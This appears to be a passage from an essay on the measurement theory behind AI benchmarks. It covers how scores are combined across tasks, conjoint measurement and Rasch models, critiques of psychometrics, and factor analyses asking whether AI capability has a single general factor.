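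Another option is to give up unrestricted domain. Rankings are single-peaked if the systems can be arranged in one line so that, in every ranking, systems place steadily lower as you move away from the top one in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule then has no cycles, provided the number of rankings is odd. With three systems, the condition means that at least one is never last. It fails in the formal logic example, where GPT-3.5 is last on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length.

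On questions about human aging, by contrast, the condition holds for GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4. The newer GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and the older GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. But the older GPT-4 is not last on any metric, and it beats each of the others on two of the three.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how often real results have this structure. With three metrics, the percentages were:

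| Models compared | Single-peaked: real results | Single-peaked: random rankings | No majority cycle: real results | No majority cycle: random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 94.4 |
| 5 | 58.8 | 11.0 | 94.0 | 67.6 |
| 9 | 22.6 | 0.004 | 80.0 | 14.2 |

Real results have far more structure than chance would produce, and majority rule often works even when the rankings aren't single-peaked. But both percentages fall as the number of models grows, and leaderboards often have dozens. The choice of metrics also matters. Rankings were single-peaked in 99.98% of cases with three accuracy metrics, but only 39.8% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

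Single-peaked rankings don't establish a single scale of capability. The line along which they order the systems can run from accurate, slow models to fast, inaccurate ones, so a system further along it makes a different compromise rather than being more capable. The line runs from worse to better only if all the tasks rank the systems identically, as on a Guttman scale.

The most common solution is to use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. If a five-point gap in coding can be compared with a five-point gap in mathematics, a weighted average meets all five conditions. Adding a third system doesn't change the averages of the first two. Indices fitted by item response models also use score sizes, but convert these sizes with an assumed curve.

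The drawback of averaging scores is that someone has to decide how much a point on one task is worth on another. Zhang and Hardt point out that improvement may be easier on some tasks, in which case an average rewards progress on those tasks more. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because they assume that a point is worth the same on every task.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that for most such words no single set of weights is correct, which makes comparisons vague. For example, a series of systems might all be slightly worse than a rival at mathematics, with each a little better at coding than the one before. The first is clearly less capable than the rival and the last is clearly more capable, but no particular system seems to be the first to overtake it.

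Vague comparisons can still have definite answers. On one account, a comparison is definitely true if it holds under every acceptable way of combining the tasks. Among systems A, B and C from the discussion of dominance, A led on task 1 and C led on tasks 2 and 3. If everyone agrees that task 1 deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight and that the other two tasks should share the rest equally, the ranking is A, C, B throughout that range, whereas dominance settles only that A is above B. Rough agreement about weights can therefore settle many comparisons, but that agreement has to come from somewhere other than the scores.

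### Tasks measured on different scales

Combining scores is even harder when they come from different types of scale. A benchmark might record both the length of the tasks a system can complete, which has a natural zero, and a quality rating on an interval scale, which doesn't. Suppose system P can complete tasks that take a person 3 hours and has a quality rating of 1, while system Q can complete tasks that take a person 1 hour and has a rating of 5. If we add the numbers, Q scores higher, 6 to 4, but if we first convert the hours to minutes, P scores higher, 181 to 65.

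If we multiply each system's task length by its quality rating, the ranking no longer depends on the unit of time. P has a task length of 3 hours and a rating of 1, while Q has a task length of 1 hour and a rating of 5, so Q wins by 5 to 3 in hours and by 300 to 180 in minutes. But the zero of the quality rating is arbitrary, so we may add 10 to every rating, and then P wins by 33 to 15. Neither change affects a ranking by task length alone or by quality alone.

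A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya shows that this result holds beyond the example. Suppose the dimensions fall into two or more groups, each with its own ordinal, interval or ratio scale, and that scores can't be compared between groups. A method for combining them must give a complete, transitive ranking for all possible scores. It must rank a system higher if it is ahead on every dimension, and tie two systems that are equal on every dimension. It must also compare two systems using only their own scores, never react abruptly to tiny changes in scores, and give the same ranking when the numbers in each group change in ways that the group's scale allows. Every method that meets these conditions ranks systems by one group alone and doesn't use the others even to break ties.

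Hedden and Nebel write that the theorem, taken at face value, could mean that there is no such thing as being more democratic overall. The same would be true of being more capable overall. However, the theorem does not cover success rates themselves, because they are fractions with no free choice of unit or zero. It applies when a success rate stands for an underlying ability that has only an ordinal or interval scale.

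If we drop the ban on abrupt reactions, other groups can break ties. In a lexicographic order, for example, task 2 counts only when two systems are exactly equal on task 1. Hedden and Nebel reject this kind of order for most concepts, because the slightest difference in one respect would outweigh any difference in another.

They think the mistake lies in the requirement about changes to the numbers. Multiplying every task length by 60 could mean that we have switched from hours to minutes, in which case the ranking should stay the same. But it could also mean that every system can now complete tasks 60 times as long, and then there is no obvious reason to keep the ranking the same. The numbers are identical in both cases, so a rule that keeps the ranking unchanged in the first case also keeps it unchanged in the second.

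Their solution is to combine the quantities themselves, such as "3 hours", instead of the number 3. For example, we might divide each task length by one hour, and each difference in quality by the difference between two chosen reference systems. Three hours and 180 minutes then both become 3. Adding the results gives a ranking that doesn't depend on the units, and neither dimension dictates the ranking. If every system's task length really tripled, P would overtake Q, which seems reasonable.

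Hedden and Nebel say that the same reply works against Arrow's theorem. They also consider arguments for keeping the stricter requirement, such as that we might be unable to tell apart two situations that differ only by such a real change, and so could not know which ranking was correct. This isn't very worrying for task lengths, because a clock would show the change. It is more worrying for ordinal ratings, where it is unclear what a real change that preserved the order would be.

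The reply removes a proof that overall capability is impossible, but it doesn't establish what overall capability is. Different reference amounts give different rankings, just as different weights do. Hedden and Nebel see having many methods to choose from as an advantage, since different concepts may need different methods. They accept that for some concepts there may be no fact about which method is right.

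### The choice of average

Even with equal weights and scores on the same scale, the ranking can depend on the type of average. The arithmetic mean adds n scores and divides by n, while the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root. A specialist with scores of (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) and an all-rounder with (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) compare as follows:

| Average | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
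| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The specialist wins on the arithmetic mean and loses on the other averages because they differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the arithmetic mean as much as raising one from 0.8 to 0.9. It increases the geometric mean as much as raising one from 0.45 to 0.9, because both changes double the score.

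This choice matters for a prominent measure of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten areas, following a leading theory of human intelligence, and give each a weight of 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%:

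| Area (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every area and higher in seven, so it dominates GPT-4 and stays ahead under any positive weights. But its overall score of 57% depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage had half the total weight and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32%.

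Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading". A system that cannot store new memories could still score 90%, though they say it would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile along with the score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same objection to equal weights. Scoring 90% on speed and zero on memory storage adds as much to the total as scoring 90% on knowledge and zero on speed, but the lack of memory seems a much more basic failure.

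Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the arithmetic mean with a family of averages. Each one raises the scores to a power p, takes their mean, and then takes the pth root. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. Lower values of p penalise weaknesses more. Fourati's own measure is the average result over all p from −1 to 1. In percent, the results are:

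| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 has therefore gone more than halfway to AGI, or about a quarter of the way, or nowhere, depending on the average.

The low figures depend heavily on the value used to replace zero scores. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With one thousandth, the geometric mean for GPT-5 would be about 31%, and with one billionth, about 8%. Fourati describes the replacement value as a minimum detectable level of competence, but nobody measured that level.

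The geometric and arithmetic means also give very different measures of progress. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. This would raise the arithmetic mean by 3 points, but the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

In support of the new measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to match, and a comparison with an easier test would have favoured the arithmetic mean.

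Fourati shows more persuasively that the same choice arises inside each area. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is itself an average over skills such as deduction, planning and adapting to unstated rules, and GPT-5 scored zero on the last. The 70% falls to 19% with a weighted geometric mean and to 5% with an unweighted one.

The choice of areas can affect the score even more than how they are averaged. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills such as movement and touch, which gives those skills no weight. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability and the other half to the mean of several kinds of reasoning. A system with full marks for reasoning and none for sensory and motor ability would score 50%.

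Another problem with that score is that it averages ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1, which are only ordinal. For reasoning, a system with one top and one bottom rating ties with a system that has two middle ratings. If the middle rating were 0.6, which would preserve the order of the ratings, the second system would win.

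## When differences in capability mean something

Weights and averages can put AI systems in order, but an order does not show whether the latest improvement was bigger than the one before. For that we need to compare the gaps between systems. Gaps in length are easy to compare, because we can lay copies of a short rod end to end along each one and count them. Luce and Suppes call such a series of equal steps a standard sequence, and give the centimetre marks on a ruler as an example.

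### Why systems don't add up like rods

Laying rods end to end behaves like addition. Joining them in a different order gives the same total length, and a rod joined to a copy of itself is longer than the rod alone. If one rod is longer than another, joining the same third rod to each leaves the first combination longer than the second.

We could combine AI systems by letting two of them attempt each task and counting a success if either succeeds. Suppose that, of ten tasks, system A can do the first six, B the last five and C the first five. A can do more than B. But A and C together can do only six tasks, while B and C can do all ten, so adding C to each reverses the order. Adding a copy of A to A gains nothing. Systems can also divide up the work or check each other's answers, but we have no reason to expect these combinations to behave any more like addition.

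### Trading ability against difficulty

In 1960 Gerard Debreu showed how to get equal intervals without such an operation. He was trying to help economists build a scale of utility from people's trade-offs between goods. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently arrived at a more general algebraic version, now known as conjoint measurement because it measures two things jointly.

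Conjoint measurement applies when an outcome depends on two factors, as an object's mass depends on its volume and its material. For AI, the outcome can be a success rate, which depends on the system and the task. The question is whether we can give each system a number for ability and each task a number for easiness, so that ability plus easiness puts the system-task pairs in the same order as their success rates. Only the order of the success rates matters, so we don't have to assume that going from 40% to 50% is as big a step as going from 80% to 90%.

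A pair of tasks can then serve the same purpose as the short rod. Suppose task y is easier than task x, and system a succeeds on y exactly as often as system b does on x. Then b's advantage in ability over a exactly offsets the extra difficulty of x. If b also succeeds on y as often as a third system, c, does on x, then c's advantage over b offsets the same extra difficulty, so the gap from a to b equals the gap from b to c. If c succeeds on x more often than b does on y, the gap from b to c is larger.

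This works only if different pairs of tasks give consistent answers. The main conditions are:

| Condition | What it requires of systems and tasks |
|---|---|
| Single cancellation | Every task ranks the systems in the same order, and every system finds the same tasks harder |
| Double cancellation | If a does at least as well on y as b does on x, and b does at least as well on z as c does on y, then a does at least as well on z as c does on x |
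| Solvability | For any system and any two tasks, there is a system that does exactly as well on the second task as the given system does on the first |
| Archimedean condition | Enough equal steps in ability will exceed the gap between any two systems |

We can check single cancellation on a graph. If we plot success rates by task, with one curve for each system, the systems keep the same order on every task when no two curves cross. The curves must also not cross when we plot success rates by system, with one curve for each task. However, single cancellation only gives us an order for the systems and an order for the tasks.

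### A table that no additive scale fits

Suppose three systems have these success rates, in percent:

| System | Task x | Task y | Task z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| b | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| c | 60 | 70 | 90 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so single cancellation holds. System c is clearly the most capable on these tasks, and system a is the least capable.

Write f for ability and g for easiness. System a's 40% on y exceeds b's 30% on x, and b's 80% on z exceeds c's 70% on y. An additive scale would therefore need

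f(a) + g(y) > f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) > f(c) + g(y)

If we add the two lines, f(b) and g(y) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

f(a) + g(z) > f(c) + g(x)

So a should do better on z than c does on x, but a scores 50% on z and c scores 60% on x. No additive scale fits the table, even if we convert the percentages to logarithms or to anything else that keeps their order.

If a, b and c are the best systems of three successive years, the failure means that we can't say whether capability accelerated, even if everyone agrees on the order of the systems. Progress sped up if we measure it against the difference between tasks x and y, but slowed down if we measure it against the difference between y and z. System b scores lower on x than a does on y (30% against 40%), so the gap from a to b is smaller than the gap between x and y. But c scores higher on x than b does on y (60% against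 55%), so the gap from b to c is larger. System b also scores higher on y than a does on z (55% against 50%), so the gap from a to b is larger than the gap between y and z. But c scores lower on y than b does on z (70% against 80%), so the gap from b to c is smaller.

Changing one number removes the conflict. If a scored 65% on z instead of 50%, these sums would have the same order as the success rates:

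| System (ability) | Task x (easiness 0) | Task y (easiness 3) | Task z (easiness 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0) | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| b (2) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| c (6) | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Every additive scale for the altered table makes the second gap larger than the first, so the claim that progress sped up is now meaningful. The table doesn't determine how much larger the second gap is. Here it is twice the first, but abilities of 0, 4 and 10 with easiness values of 0, 5 and 12 also fit the table, and they make it only one and a half times as large.

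Solvability and the Archimedean condition remove this freedom. Together with the cancellation conditions, they fix the numbers up to the choice of zero and unit, which gives an interval scale. Solvability requires a supply of systems and tasks with no awkward gaps. Published models don't provide one, though saved stages of a training run might fill some of the gaps. No finite table can test either condition directly, but the logician Dana Scott showed in 1964 that further cancellation conditions, applied to larger and larger tables, can test them indirectly. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines when comparisons among a finite set of objects can fix a scale. The closest AI counterpart to such a set is a list of models and benchmarks.

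Even a perfect interval scale of this kind leaves open whether to add ability and easiness or multiply them. Luce and Suppes point out that any additive scale can be converted into an equivalent multiplicative one. Additive abilities of 0, 1 and 2 can become 1, 2 and 4, so the same results again fit both steady and accelerating progress. The results do establish that the same change of task offsets each of the two improvements, and "progress was steady" has a definite meaning if it means that.

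### Item response models

Conjoint measurement treats every difference in success rates as exact, but real success rates contain chance. Item response models build chance in from the start. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and sets the logarithm of the odds equal to ability minus difficulty:

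log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty. One more unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds on every task, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7:

| Ability | Task of difficulty 0 | Task of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |

The first unit of ability adds 23 percentage points on the easier task and 15 on the harder one, but the two gains count as equal in the model. The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same constant to both leaves them unchanged. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), which fits the model to a mathematics exam, sets the scale's zero point by making the difficulties sum to zero.

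The link function, the curve that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a success rate, matters most near 0% and 100%. With the Rasch model's logistic curve, improving from 99% to 99.9% on a task requires a slightly larger increase in ability than improving from 50% to 90%. With a curve based on the normal distribution, another common choice, the first improvement requires only about 60% as large an increase as the second. Results on a single task can't show which curve is right. Results on many tasks could if they met the conditions of conjoint measurement, because the order of the success rates would then determine the abilities, and we could estimate the curve from the data. Without such evidence, both the curve and the intervals between abilities are assumptions.

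The two-parameter model gives each task its own slope, so that log-odds equal α(θ − b). A steep slope means that success rates rise quickly as ability increases. Take two tasks of difficulty 0, with slopes of 1 and 3:

| Ability | Slope 1 | Slope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |

The second task is harder than the first for the weaker system and easier for the stronger one, so single cancellation fails. The stronger system still does better on both tasks. But one unit of ability now adds 1 to the log-odds of success on the first task and 3 on the second, so a fixed difference in easiness can't account for the gap between the tasks.

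The equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a separate slope for each benchmark, so it is a two-parameter model. Its intervals are equal only if log-odds rise linearly with ability, which the model assumes. More elaborate versions of conjoint measurement cover rules that combine addition and multiplication, but they require a third factor that researchers can vary separately, and researchers cannot change a benchmark's slope without changing the benchmark.

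### Keeping the order and giving up the intervals

Mokken scaling doesn't assume a specific shape for the curve relating ability to the chance of success. Its basic model, as *Smoothness-constrained model for nonparametric item response theory* (2017) describes it, requires the chance of success on every task to rise with a single ability, and results on different tasks to be independent once we know a system's ability. A stricter version also requires that the curves for different tasks don't cross, which gives the tasks an order too.

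Under the basic model, systems with more correct answers tend to have higher ability, but the sizes of the gaps in ability have no meaning, because we can stretch any part of the ability scale and adjust the success curves to match without changing any predicted success rate. The model can therefore support a claim that one system is more capable than another, but not a claim that progress has sped up.

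Mokken scaling can be used to check the order. Suppose 80 of 100 systems solve an easy task and 40 solve a hard one. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect 8 systems to solve the hard task and fail the easy one. If only 2 do, the scaling coefficient is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. It would be 1 on a perfect Guttman scale and about 0 if the results were unrelated.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) adapts this idea to find flawed questions in AI benchmarks. For each pair of questions, their method finds the rising curve that best predicts the results on one from the results on the other, and calculates how much of the variation the curve explains. This figure is made negative if systems that do well on one question tend to do badly on the other. A question with a low average across its pairs is suspect. On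 three AI benchmarks and two tests for people, the method was consistently among the best at ranking known bad questions ahead of good ones.

The method finds questions with wrong answer keys, but it can also flag sound questions that require a different skill. Hardy and colleagues count a question as bad if it tests something outside the benchmark's intended subject. That is sensible for cleaning up a mathematics test, but it would be circular as a way to find out whether AI capability has one dimension, because removing the questions that don't fit makes the rest look more unidimensional.

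*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a much stronger assumption for the same purpose, namely that the number of correct answers contains all the information that a model's answers give about its ability. Together with independence between questions, this leads to the Rasch model, which implies positive correlations between questions. A question that breaks this pattern is then more likely to be invalid. This may be a good way to find errors, but it assumes the Rasch model and attributes any misfit to the questions.

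### Michell's charge against psychometrics

In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, the psychologist Joel Michell (2000), a longtime critic of psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, divides measurement into two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether an attribute is a quantity, with differences that add up. The instrumental task is to build tests that estimate its amount. Michell argues that psychometricians took for granted that the attributes they test are quantities, going straight to the instrumental task without ever seriously attempting the scientific one.

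Michell calls this pathological because a field accepted a hypothesis without testing it and hid the fact that it hadn't been tested. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals according to a rule, which made the hypothesis seem unnecessary. Conjoint measurement offered a way to test the hypothesis from 1964 onwards, but textbooks and courses mostly ignored the theory. Michell's explanation is that psychologists gained scientific standing and customers from the language of measurement. The later paper *Thorndike's Credo* describes the underlying mistake as the belief that all ordered attributes are quantitative.

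Michell sees no reason to think that only quantities could plausibly explain test results, which makes the charge more serious. The patterns of right and wrong answers behind the scores form only a partial order, and partially ordered levels of ability would explain them just as well.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept part of the criticism. Classical test theory defines a person's true score as the average over endless imagined repetitions of a test, so no data could refute it. But they argue that researchers routinely test item response models against data and often reject them. Such a test examines several assumptions at once, including that the attribute is a quantity, that only one attribute is involved, and that the model's curve has the right shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own.

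This is a good answer to the accusation of pathology, but it provides little evidence that the scale has equal intervals. If a model doesn't fit the data, it is unclear which assumption was wrong. Even if it does fit, a stretched version of its ability scale would fit equally well with the curves bent to match. A good fit can show at most that the data suit a simple curve.

They also argue that an attribute can be a quantity even if double cancellation fails. For example, a question might be harder for very intelligent people because they think of a more complicated answer than the one the examiner wanted. The additive pattern would then break down, but intelligence could still be a quantity. They consider it very unlikely that any set of questions has exactly equal slopes. This is a fair point about whether a quantity exists. But if the additive pattern fails, something else has to show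 which differences in ability are equal, and they don't say what.

### Is the Rasch model conjoint measurement?

Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe the Rasch model as a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement, a view that several psychometricians have held since the 1970s. The mathematical case is that the probability of success in the model increases with ability minus difficulty, so the probabilities satisfy both cancellation conditions exactly.

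George Karabatsos and Andrew Kyngdon, among others, dispute the claim. Conjoint measurement derives numbers from an observed order, while the Rasch model starts with numbers and predicts chances of success, which nobody observes directly. Fitting the model to data that violate the conditions of conjoint measurement still produces an ability estimate for every system. The model has the structure that conjoint measurement requires if it is true, but obtaining these estimates does not show that it is.

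Oddly, the Rasch model's information about the size of the gaps comes entirely from the randomness in the results. If we remove chance from the model, each curve jumps suddenly from 0% to 100%, and the result is a Guttman scale, which gives only an order.

In AI benchmarks, much of this apparent randomness comes from variety among the questions. Suppose each system always solves every question below a certain difficulty and none above it. A benchmark with 40 easy questions and 10 hard ones spreads out the scores of weak systems and bunches those of strong ones, while one with 10 easy and 40 hard questions does the opposite. The gaps between scores reflect how many questions the benchmark's designers wrote at each level of difficulty.

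### Tests on people, and the lack of tests on AI

Researchers have occasionally tested the cancellation conditions on people, with mixed results. In 1979, Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer found considerable violations in answers to a questionnaire about convicts' parole, but not in Danish soldiers' intelligence test results. In 1993, Lazar Stankov and Andrew Cregan studied how well people completed series of letters, varying the memory load and the time allowed. Their results supported the conditions, but their tables had only three rows and three columns.

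A table that small passes easily. If there are no ties, 42 orders of the nine success rates satisfy single cancellation, and only 6 of these violate double cancellation. If all 42 were equally likely, a table would pass by chance six times out of seven. The test is much harder to pass with larger tables.

Chance errors can do the opposite and make a true additive pattern appear to fail. In 2001, Karabatsos developed a statistical method that allows for these errors. Kyngdon applied it in 2011 to a reading test whose questions already had difficulty ratings from Lexile, a commercial reading scale. The conditions held only after Kyngdon rearranged the table in a way that contradicted those ratings. This counts against the Lexile scale more than against the idea that reading ability is a quantity, but it shows that a scale in practical use can fail to meet the conditions.

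No one appears to have published a test of double cancellation on AI results. Perrier suggests that if "more capable" proved to be transitive and consistent across repeated tests, researchers might be able to show that an ordinal or interval scale exists. Those two findings alone would support only an ordinal scale. Broad sets of tasks may not support even that, because the models' ranking differed between some categories in all three collections of votes that Shan and colleagues studied. Double cancellation is worth testing mainly on narrower sets of tasks where the systems' ranking stays the same.

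AI systems should be easier to test than people because we can run them on the same task as often as we can afford, without their remembering earlier attempts. People remember repeated questions, so classical test theory relies on hypothetical repetitions. In the table that violated double cancellation, the crucial difference was between 50% and 60%. With 100 attempts at each task, that difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily be luck. With 1,000 attempts, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

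### Gaps that no number of steps can cross

The Archimedean condition seems harmless for lengths, since enough short rods laid end to end will extend past any long one. Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that it might fail for machine intelligence. Suppose there is an endless series of systems, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and another system significantly more intelligent than all of them. If every significant improvement must add at least a fixed amount r to a system's score, then the scores in the series eventually pass any number, including the score of the system supposed to be above them all. Therefore, no assignment of real numbers can represent these improvements correctly.

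Alexander gives an example from computer science. The running time of an algorithm may grow in proportion to n, n², n³ and so on, where n is the size of the input. Each of these grows much faster than the one before, but 2ⁿ eventually outgrows them all. Similarly, we can start with the standard axioms of arithmetic and repeatedly add the statement that the theory so far is consistent. Each new theory is stronger than the last, and a further theory can include the statement that all of them together are consistent.

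Real numbers can still represent the order in such cases. For example, the systems in the series could have scores of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the system above them all could have a score of 1. But the steps must shrink towards zero, so a chart of the scores would show progress levelling off even though every improvement was significant.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), an earlier paper by Alexander, uses ordinals instead of real numbers. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, so 0, 1, 2 and so on are followed by ω, then ω + 1. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than all those it can recognise from their descriptions as computer programs. An agent that recognises every finite number but no infinite ordinal gets ω. Any two ordinals are either equal or one is larger, so this scale can compare every pair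 of agents. But it covers one very specialised kind of knowledge in idealised agents, and it doesn't measure how often a real system would succeed at a task.

Alexander considers it plausible, but not proven, that intelligence violates the Archimedean condition. No benchmark could establish this, because a violation requires infinitely many systems and a benchmark scores only finitely many. Infinite values do occur in practice, but for a different reason. If a system solves every task on a test, the Rasch model's best estimate of its ability is infinite, because any finite ability would imply some chance of failure. Adding tasks that the system sometimes fails makes the estimate finite.

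## What correlated benchmark scores show

Most of the evidence for a single scale of AI capability comes from correlations. Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained it. Researchers who apply similar methods to AI usually find that one number summarises benchmark scores well. It is much less clear what that number measures, or whether it puts the systems in order.

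### Correlations, components and factors

The correlation between two benchmarks is 1 if the systems' scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of benchmarks. If all the correlations are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

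Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that has the largest variance, a measure of spread, across systems. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second has the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Researchers usually rescale the scores beforehand so that each benchmark has a variance of 1. The variances of all the components then add up to the number of benchmarks, so a component's share of the total is its variance divided by that number.

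Suppose five tests all correlate with one another at 0.3. This is a weak relation. Scores on one test explain only 9% of the variance in scores on another, and if scores follow a normal distribution, any two tests disagree about which of two randomly chosen systems is better about 40% of the time. Yet the first principal component, which weights the tests equally, has a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, or 44% of the total of 5. The other four components have 14% each. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% as the typical share for the first component in human tests, so 44% could be mistaken for evidence of general intelligence.

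The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. With k tests that all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. At a correlation of 0.3, it is 65% for two tests and 34% for twenty.

Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations instead of the total variance. In the simplest version, a system's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here g is the general factor, λᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the factor affects the score, and eᵢ is the part of the score specific to that test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that principal component analysis in effect leaves out the specific part. For the five tests, each loading is the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55. The factor explains 30% of the total variance but all of the variance the tests share. The same data can therefore support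 a figure of 30%, 44% or 100%, and studies of AI differ in which kind they report.

The specific part can contain luck and skills that only one test requires. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a single-factor model that treats the whole specific part as measurement error. If that is right and all the loadings are positive, then with enough attempts every test would rank the systems in the same order, so an ordinal scale would exist. If the specific part is skill, some systems really are better at one test and worse at another. One score per system on each test can't distinguish luck from skill, but repeated attempts could.

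### The evidence for one dominant factor

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks, including summarising news and solving school mathematics problems. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. The researchers identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (explaining 33% of the variance), reasoning (17%) and language modelling, meaning the prediction of the next word (31%).

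Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If the training caused both differences, it raised one ability and lowered another. Whether it made the models more capable would then depend on how much weight each ability is given. However, 29 models are few for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, with a fit index of 0.70 where researchers usually want at least 0.90. The factors also correlated at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie them.

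Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a much stronger general factor. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Correlations among the 12 tests averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

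Yet a model with only one factor didn't fit these data well. Its fit index was 0.814, below the 0.95 that Ilić and Gignac required. They reached an acceptable fit only by adding a factor for knowledge and reading, along with extra links between three pairs of similar tests. A general factor can therefore dominate data that have more than one dimension. Three tests of factual knowledge also correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, and no test covered spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor.

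Newer analyses cover harder benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023, and it gives every benchmark a positive weight. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

The second component was only borderline significant but easy to interpret. It gave positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer and negative weights to understanding video and to very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Two models with the same general score can therefore differ predictably in what they are good at. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites this result as a reason to develop multidimensional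 versions of its scale.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, taken from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. A loading of 0.76 leaves 42% of a benchmark's variance unexplained by that factor.

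*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the same firm's results from July 2026, covering 96 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks. The first component explained 79% of the variance. Even unrelated scores produce a fairly large first component by chance, so Zhu decided how many components to keep by comparing them with those from random data of the same shape. The first component had a variance of 9.53, above the random-data threshold of 1.79. No other component passed its threshold.

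| Study | Systems | Benchmarks or tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor with 66% of the variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | first factor with 72% of the shared variance |
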